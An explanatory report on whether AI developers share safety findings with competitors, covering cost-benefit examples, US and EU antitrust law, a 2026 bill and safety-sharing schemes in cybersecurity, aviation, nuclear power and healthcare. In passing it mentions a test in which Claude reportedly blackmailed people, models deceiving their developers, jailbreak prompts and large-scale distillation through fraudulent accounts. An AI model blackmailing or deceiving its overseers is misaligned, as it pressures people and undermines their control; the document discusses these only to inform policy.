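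A's managers may also care about the public. If they value each dollar of public benefit at more than 35 cents of profit, the public's $20 million outweighs A's loss of $7 million. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume that companies are purely profit-driven to study a pessimistic case, but they do not find that assumption plausible. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them behave that way.

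### What the costs and gains consist of

The biggest drawback of sharing a finding like the detector, which attracts customers, is probably losing the lead over competitors. That loss is much smaller for the prompts, since every developer has the same flaw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

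Sharing a finding can lead to legal disputes over who may use it, and someone harmed by A's model could use A's warning to prove that A knew about the flaw. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the possibility of antitrust action may also deter developers from working together, even if their fears are unfounded.

A risks embarrassment when it shares a finding that reveals a problem it has not solved. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a developer may also hide a remedy that works but is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the developer wasn't using it. One reader commented that the press had vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had blackmailed people in tests. Another reader disagreed and blamed Anthropic's own marketing. Sharing in confidence reduces the risk of bad publicity,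 though A's competitors still learn about its failure.

The most predictable drawback of sharing is the staff time it takes. Someone has to write up the finding, remove unrelated secrets and answer questions, often while the same team is preparing a release.

The gains are harder to estimate. If sharing prevents accidents at other developers, it lowers the risk of harsh regulation or a loss of public trust in AI generally. It may also persuade other developers to reciprocate. A good reputation can attract customers and researchers, but it comes mainly from publishing, since outsiders never see what A tells the Forum. Customers may not reward that reputation much either. Another reader of the essay argued that customers would pay to avoid everyday failures, but not to reduce a catastrophic risk that falls on all of humanity.

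### Two ways to make sharing pay

Legal protection can reduce the cost of sharing. In the example, if A gets nothing in return, it gains from sharing only if its cost falls below $3 million. Suppose the $10 million consists of $5 million in lost lead, $2 million in legal exposure, $2 million in embarrassment, and $1 million in staff time. If the law prevented competitors from selling the detector, it might save A $4 million of the lost lead. If it also removed all the legal exposure and $1.5 million of the embarrassment, A's cost would fall to $2.5 million, and A would gain $500,000.

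That is a lot to expect from legal protection. An agreement that only halved the cost would still leave A $2 million worse off. For the prompts, the cost without an agreement might be only $4 million, so even modest protection could be enough.

The other remedy is to exclude companies that do not contribute. If a company that withholds its finding also loses access to the others' findings, it gives up benefits worth $30 million to save $7 million. Exclusion cannot stop it from benefiting when other companies have fewer accidents. But even if that benefit made up half of the $30 million, the company would get $15 million by withholding, compared with $23 million by sharing.

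One weakness of excluding a company is that it harms the company's users, who remain exposed to a flaw that others have repaired. A group could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to everyone and reserving useful tools, such as the detector, for contributors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a similar division for a joint research project between countries. The project would publish safety insights but offer commercially valuable innovations to its members, to encourage countries to join.

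The more serious weakness is that the group cannot exclude a company for withholding a finding nobody else knows about. B could contribute an old jailbreak every month and keep its best work to itself. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests letting outside auditors see all of a developer's safety research in confidence, which would make this easier to detect. The auditors would still need to judge which findings mattered.

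### Do developers withhold safety research?

Developers keep some safety research to themselves, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, and *On closed-door AI safety research* collects much of it.

Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how openly the company shares its safety research. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks.

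According to the essay, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than rivals. The embargo was apparently not specific to safety papers, so it is only indirect evidence of withheld safety research.

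A prominent Anthropic employee told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt the business, though it did not publish everything. Another Anthropic researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish" but weighed how useful the work would be against the effort of publishing it.

The evidence of commercial secrecy is better in the driverless car industry. The essay describes a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI developers may think the same way, but driverless car companies have to demonstrate that their cars are safe before deploying them, so safety knowledge may be worth more in that industry.

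Companies may leave research unpublished for reasons other than profit. According to the essay, most unpublished research is probably explained by lack of time or by the work being too minor to publish. A developer may also share work privately with competitors, and one former OpenAI employee said breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway.

Developers also publish some safety claims without enough detail for others to check them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper about a leading AI conference, argues that in most machine learning research, more important claims come with fuller disclosure, but in frontier AI safety they often come with less. If that is right, counting published papers would understate how much developers withhold.

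### When competitors cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. By "cooperate" they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, not sharing findings, but the conditions also fit the worked example:

| Condition | In the example | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A expects the others to share | A record of useful exchanges |
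| Shared upside | Each company gains 23 if all share | Findings that more members can use |
| Low exposure | A loses 7 if it alone shares | Confidentiality and legal protection |
| Low advantage | A keeps 30 if it alone withholds | Excluding companies that do not contribute |
| Shared downside | Nobody gains if nobody shares | Better awareness of what an industry-wide accident would cost |

In the example, withholding pays A $7 million more even if A is certain that the others will share, so trust alone doesn't solve the problem. Trust starts to matter once the group excludes companies that withhold. Suppose A must share its finding first, and either all five competitors will follow or none will. A then risks $7 million for a chance to gain $23 million, so sharing is worthwhile if A thinks the others are more than about 23% likely to follow.

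Cooperation is also easier if the companies expect to deal with each other repeatedly. A company that withholds a finding today may lose access to the others' findings for years. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress could make the situation more like a one-time interaction. A developer that expects to be far ahead by next year has less reason to worry that its competitors will withhold their findings then.

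Competition also affects how fast companies develop new capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

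In a paper on research speed, Gan finds that developers would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that publishing safety findings has different effects. The paper also holds safety effort fixed, so it does not predict whether companies will share safety findings.

In the model, developers race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Sharing findings could also make safety research more productive, so some of the benefit of sharing might be lost in the same way.

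### When publication helps attackers

Publishing a finding that helps attackers can do more harm than good. If A publishes the prompts immediately, smaller developers gain $10 million because they can repair their models, but attackers cause $80 million of harm before every developer has made repairs. The total gain of $43 million becomes a loss of $27 million. If A instead publishes after giving the larger developers time to make repairs, and the harm falls to $5 million, the total gain is $48 million.

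Waiting does not help if some models will never be repaired. A developer that has released a model's parameters cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so prompts that work on those copies may remain dangerous indefinitely.

Some safety findings are dangerous because they also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of risky capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, but it also helped make chatbots commercially successful, and the profits paid for more capability research.

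Confidentiality is less useful for findings of this kind because the competitors that receive them are the companies best able to exploit them. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to share. For example, the intermediary could pass on a test that detects deception in a model but hold back an explanation of the model's inner workings that would also show competitors how to train a stronger one.

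## Does competition law permit the sharing?

A club that excludes non-contributors gives A a reason to share, but it is also an agreement among the largest companies in a market. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise of confidentiality among competitors can draw scrutiny under that rule.

One concern is that the members might discuss more than the flaw. Suppose A explains the prompts on a confidential call, and a competitor asks whether A will postpone its next model to deal with them. If A answers, five rivals learn something about its launch date and can plan their own launches and prices around it. Customers and officials cannot tell whether the conversation stayed on the flaw, because everyone on the call has promised secrecy.

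The sharing may also affect outsiders. A small developer that cannot get the detector may lose customers to the six companies that have it, and may complain that those companies agreed to exclude the developer.

The members could also agree to compete less on safety itself. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to share pollution-control technology and had used the agreement to delay installing it. The companies settled before trial. Similarly, if the six developers agreed that none would install A's detector before the others were ready, A would have less reason to build a better one.

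The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the federal rules. As Felstead explains, state attorneys general and private claimants can also sue, and private claimants bring most of the cases. They can normally recover three times their losses.

### What courts condemn outright

US courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning that the companies' reasons do not matter. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

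Public safety does not automatically count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for customers, including for their safety.

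This is less of a problem for A than it sounds, because sharing its detector benefits competition by giving customers a choice between six better products. Companies that agree to release nothing for six months cannot make that argument, since they are offering customers less in order to protect the public.

| What the members share or agree | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| The prompts, the detector and the failed fixes | Judged by effects; low risk if each member still decides for itself what to build and sell |
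| Test results for an unreleased model | Judged by effects; higher risk, because they may show how advanced the model is |
| Release dates, prices or spending on training | Judged by effects if the members only exchange them; high risk, because a court may infer a secret agreement |
| A promise to delay a model | Possibly condemned outright as a limit on output |

An October 2026 law-firm note on Mondaq makes a similar distinction. It compares exchanges about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and treats release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as more competitively sensitive. It advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep their decisions independent and consider whom they are excluding. In A's case, a lawyer could approve the agenda for each call, and A could describe the flaw without mentioning its own launch date.

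Felstead shows how much the form of a delay matters. He examines a scheme by the researchers Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. It has four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn this outright.
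- Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. This may still limit output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables. If A finds the flaw two weeks before a launch, it can safely postpone its own launch and warn its competitors, but it should not ask them to postpone theirs.

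### What guidance US companies have

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies assessed collaborations and set out "safety zones" for those they would not normally challenge. The general zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. The Forum's six members almost certainly exceed that, so they lost some reassurance but probably no firm protection.

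The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, reports that the comment period closed in May. Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, used it to ask for guidance on AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by late November.

The agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity is more directly useful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that lawyers had been warning companies against sharing cyber threat information with competitors. The agencies replied that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, output or business plans.

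A's prompts are much like the technical signature of a cyberattack, and its detector is a defensive measure, so the same reasoning should apply to both. It applies less clearly to a finding that a model deceives its own developer, since no outsider is attacking. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the government was considering whether to update the guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

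Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, far too slow for an urgent flaw. But the Forum could ask once about its standing rules, such as the three categories of information and the nine permitted uses, and then send warnings under them without waiting for a letter on each one.

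Letters and policy statements do not bind state governments or private claimants. A customer could still sue over an exchange that the Justice Department had approved, though Mondaq notes that courts may find the agencies' views persuasive.

### The 1993 research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which expanded a 1984 law on joint research, offers firmer protection because courts have to apply it. They must judge a covered venture by the rule of reason, including in claims under state antitrust law.

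The act also reduces damages for companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A successful claimant then recovers its actual losses, with interest and legal costs, instead of three times its losses. The agencies publish a notice naming the companies and describing the venture in general terms, so A would not have to reveal its findings.

Covered ventures include joint experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. A group that pools jailbreaks and test results should therefore be able to qualify. But the act excludes:

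- exchanges of information about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need;
- most agreements about how members market or supply their own products, which would include an agreement to delay a model;
- restrictions on selling or sharing inventions that members made outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misappropriation.

The last exclusion matters to A because it built its detector before giving it to the group. A rule against selling the detector to banks restricts the use of an outside invention, so the rule has to fit the exception for preventing misappropriation. A can more easily rely on that exception if the detector is a well-documented trade secret.

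Just Security argues that the act will rarely help AI developers, because formal contracts do not suit fast-moving research. This is a fair objection when an engineer wants to call a counterpart at another company at short notice, but it is weaker for a group whose members have already signed an agreement.

### The EU rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits are large enough and reach consumers. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research agreements. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, so the leading developers would probably have to justify their agreement under Article 101 itself.

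The regulation is also a poor fit for A's exchange. It covers research that companies carry out jointly or pay each other to do, not the exchange of findings they already have. It normally requires every party to have full access to the final results, which would not suit A if it wanted to license an improved detector to B alone.

European officials are willing to punish agreements about technical standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers can share a safeguard without creating this problem, provided they do not also agree not to offer a better one.

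### The 2026 bill, clause by clause

The main proposal for new US legislation is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House. It is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct: exchanging information or assistance about a covered risk, and agreeing to delay or limit an AI system in order to reduce one. "Assistance" includes software and staff, so A could send its detector and an engineer to explain it. There are six covered risks:

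- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or uses an AI system in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure with a significant effect on security, public health or safety.
- People become substantially less able to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
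- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these results.
- A system is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

A's prompts are covered if they make models help with a nerve agent. A separate flaw that only makes models insult users or write fraudulent emails would not be covered, so the companies would have to rely on existing law when discussing it.

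The exchange must be in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, but the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. The detector is a difficult case because it also makes a model more attractive to customers. A could argue that the purpose is to prevent misuse and that the better product is a side effect. The protection for exchanges does not cover price or cost information, so A should not tell its competitors that the detector halves running costs. It also does not cover price-fixing, market division, monopolisation or boycotts.

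Recipients must use what they receive for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If B gives the detector to its banking team, B loses its protection, but A should keep its own because the condition applies only to the recipient. B's controls would also help A show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect a trade secret.

The bill gives a company a defence to a lawsuit, but the company must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Someone can therefore still sue A, and A may have to pay lawyers and hand over documents before it wins.

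Before a coordinated delay, the companies must also notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they do not need the department's approval. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that violates antitrust law if the companies cannot prove their defence or if the arrangement would probably increase the covered risks overall. A pause by careful developers might increase them if it let a careless developer take the lead.

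The bill would exempt these notices from public records requests and let officials use them only to decide whether to seek a court order. But this protection covers only what companies send to the department about a delay. The introduced text does not address whether sharing a finding with a competitor waives trade secret protection. A company could win its antitrust case and still lose the trade secret if a court decided that the principal persons in the industry now knew it.

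### How the text changed and what happened to it

Supporters first tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. The House version from June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave companies much less certainty. Either the Justice Department or the FTC could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Companies also had to notify both agencies of a delay.

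Schiff and Banks submitted a Senate version on 13 July, which the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) prints among that day's amendments. It was still narrower on delay than the bill introduced ten days later. It protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, but left doubt about whether the agreement to delay was also protected. The later bill expressly protects the agreement. It also adds distillation by foreign adversaries to the first covered risk and drops threats to "national economic security" from the clause on infrastructure.

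The proposal's fate is unclear. The July amendment was left "on the table", meaning the Senate had not voted on it but could take it up later. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described continuing efforts to add chip export limits to the final bill. No public report confirms that the antitrust exemption is still in the bill.

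If Congress does not pass the proposal before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff and his House co-sponsor George Whitesides belong to the party that won majorities in both houses in November.

### Do developers need an exemption?

According to Holland & Knight, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that some coordination to slow development would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. OpenAI said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. The two positions are compatible, since discussing standards is different from agreeing to slow development. Google is the only frontier developer named as a supporter of the July bill in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

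The argument for legal certainty is that the law may already allow most safety sharing, but engineers cannot get a quick answer from their lawyers. An antitrust assessment depends heavily on the facts, and a cautious lawyer can always say no. Small developers have even less legal help. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony to Congress that the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. This testimony suggests the distillation sharing reported in April was more limited than the headlines implied.

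Distillation also shows the harm the delay causes. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each company sees only part of such a campaign, and when one company blocks a group of accounts, the people running them can move to another company.

Officials have given the companies some reason to be cautious. In April, Omeed Assefi, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division monitored information sharing between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was also open to "creative solutions".

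Most of the evidence that antitrust law prevents sharing comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article was written by people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. In the worked example, all of A's legal exposure came to $2 million of its $10 million cost. Without that exposure, A would still lose $5 million by sharing.

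Current and former officials doubt that an exemption is necessary. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work, as Mondaq reports. Woodward invited the developers to bring him their concerns, but said in mid-September that none had asked for a meeting. By 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

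Ferguson's concern would arise if, for example, the leading developers agreed that every new model must pass tests that cost $20 million. They could afford this, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank could not. According to aicentral, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models reach the market.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts in November. Most rejected an exemption, but many welcomed guidance or prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. However, the Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is a much harder case than sharing a jailbreak.

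The objections to an exemption are strong for coordinated delays and common standards, because the leading companies could gain at the expense of smaller ones. They are weak for A's prompts, because companies don't compete by leaving a competitor's model open to misuse, and outsiders lose little if six companies repair the same flaw. The July bill covers both delays and technical findings, so opposition to exempting delays could also defeat protection for technical findings.

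## What have confidential safety schemes in other industries achieved?

The July bill borrows much of its design from an existing law on cyberattacks, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. US airlines, nuclear power companies and hospitals also have schemes for sharing embarrassing safety information in confidence, and the oldest dates from 1976. All four give some idea of what legal protection can achieve.

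### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop an attack. These definitions appear in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of seven federal bodies.

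The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a company to share either kind of information with the federal government or another company for a cybersecurity purpose. The recipient must obey any lawful limits the sharer sets, so if the act covered A's detector, A could forbid B from selling it. Both companies must protect the information from unauthorised access.

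The act's protections depend partly on who receives the information:

| Protection | Sharing with the federal government | Sharing with another company |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Yes, if the company uses the approved channels | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption | Not needed | Yes, but not for prices, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Exemption from public records requests | Yes | Not needed |
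| Limits on use by regulators | Yes | Not needed |
| Sharing does not waive trade secret protection | Yes | No such rule |

The last row matters most to A. The non-waiver clause in the U.S. Code applies to providing information "to the Federal Government" and does not mention other recipients. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the clause as protecting "shared information" in general, but the clause is narrower. If A sent its detector to the government and five competitors, the clause would cover only the disclosure to the government.

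Under another section of the U.S. Code, nothing in the act takes away trade secret rights, so B could not argue that the act itself had ended A's rights. B could still argue that the detector stopped being secret once all the leading developers had it, because the act leaves that question to ordinary trade secret law.

The act's protection from lawsuits is stronger than the defence in the July bill, which a company would have to prove. It covers sharing and receiving information, but not everything a recipient later does with it. The act also doesn't require anyone to act on a warning, though other laws might.

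### Has the cyber act increased sharing?

The best official figures are for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service that passes cyber threat indicators between participants' computers in real time. They come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
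|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single participants caused most of the swings in volume. Sharing collapsed in 2022 because a federal body that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 after one cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants.

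The legal protections did not change during these years, so they cannot explain either the rise or the fall. The Record reported that an earlier review had attributed falling participation partly to the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

The totals also don't measure how useful the information was. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the information's quality. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those ten found the service useful, but people who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it.

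The joint report found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, but it mainly examined whether agencies had followed the act. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecommunications networks. The act may have helped, but companies under attack by the same hackers would have had good reason to cooperate without it. None of these reviews measures how much companies share directly with each other, the kind of sharing A is considering.

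### The lapses since September 2025

The act originally had a ten-year term, and Congress has kept it alive since then with short extensions:

- It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February 2026. This applied retroactively and ran to 30 September. It changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.
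- A temporary funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. But the Senate has not begun debating its own version, after a motion to do so failed in July, according to MeriTalk. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

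In early December, lawmakers feared the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that they had also not agreed how to fund the government after 11 December. Another temporary funding law would probably extend the cyber act, as the last one did, but Congress had not yet passed one.

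The first lapse is a rough test of whether the protections matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the lapse appeared to have a limited effect on sharing. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension.

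This does not show that the protections are useless. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to renew the act. Daniel also thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. A company that already has contracts, trusted contacts and working software may carry on without the act, while one that has never shared may wait for the law to become clear.

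### Aviation

The main US system for reporting aviation mistakes was set up after a safety warning at one airline failed to reach pilots at another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about it.

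Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database.

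FAA rules forbid the agency to use safety reports sent to NASA against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This gives pilots a personal reason to report. NASA has received about two million reports.

Since 2007, airlines have pooled more sensitive data in a separate programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds flight recordings and crew reports from airlines that operate nearly all US commercial flights. An airline can compare itself with the whole industry but cannot see a named competitor's data. Federal law protects the data from public records requests, and the programme's rules limit its use to safety.

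The programme has led to some specific changes. In the San Francisco Bay area, for instance, pooled data showed that cockpit alarms were repeatedly warning crews about high ground, and this fairly clearly led officials to change the approach procedures.

The number of lives saved by sharing is much harder to estimate. A joint government and industry safety team reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. During that decade airlines also installed better terrain warning equipment, improved training and replaced older aircraft. Incident data helped the team choose some of those measures, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened without the data.

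Collecting warnings does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route, even though evidence of the danger had existed for years.

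### Nuclear power

US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear power plant in the country is a member. Members exchange reports of equipment failures and mistakes, and a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant about every two years.

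INPO does not publish the grades it gives plants, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A poorly run plant can therefore raise its owner's premiums and embarrass its chief executive in front of other members.

Private pressure has not always been enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, describes how the institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. The shutdown gave the company a reason to listen when INPO then pressed its board harder, and the two most senior executives left.

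The industry's record improved greatly after 1980. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output that year and about 90% in the early 2000s, and unplanned automatic shutdowns became much rarer. But INPO began work just as the NRC was tightening its rules after Three Mile Island, so their effects are difficult to separate.

Changes in ownership also helped. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that selling plants to competing power companies and concentrating ownership raised operating performance by about 10%. INPO reviewed both the plants that went through these changes and those that did not, so its reviews cannot easily explain the difference.

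INPO also gave some of its incident reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. A public interest group requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which led to the main court case on the scheme, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

The full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC. It held that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The majority thought forced disclosure could make companies less willing to cooperate. The NRC could have ordered the industry to provide reports, but those might have been less candid. In dissent, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that a company could now make information confidential by keeping it from the public for long enough.

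The Supreme Court later adopted a similar approach to confidential business information in *Argus Leader*. *Critical Mass* is useful to A because the court treated INPO's reports as confidential even though INPO's members already had them. A could therefore win against a journalist who requested its test records and still lose a trade secret case against B over the same records.

### Health care

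Hospitals have worried that injured patients' lawyers would use internal reports of mistakes against them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send such reports to a patient safety organisation, which analyses them and can share anonymised lessons with other hospitals. The federal government keeps a list of approved organisations, but hospitals do not have to join one.

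The act makes these reports privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally cannot demand them or use them in court. It states that a permitted disclosure does not waive this protection, which usually continues afterwards. This rule is broader than the cyber act's non-waiver clause because it also covers some disclosures between private bodies. However, the privilege restricts the use of reports as evidence and does not decide whether information is a trade secret.

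The privilege does not cover a patient's ordinary medical records, and courts have disagreed about other documents. Kentucky's highest court held in 2014 that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold an incident report that state rules required it to make. In 2017 Florida's highest court held that the act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical mistakes.

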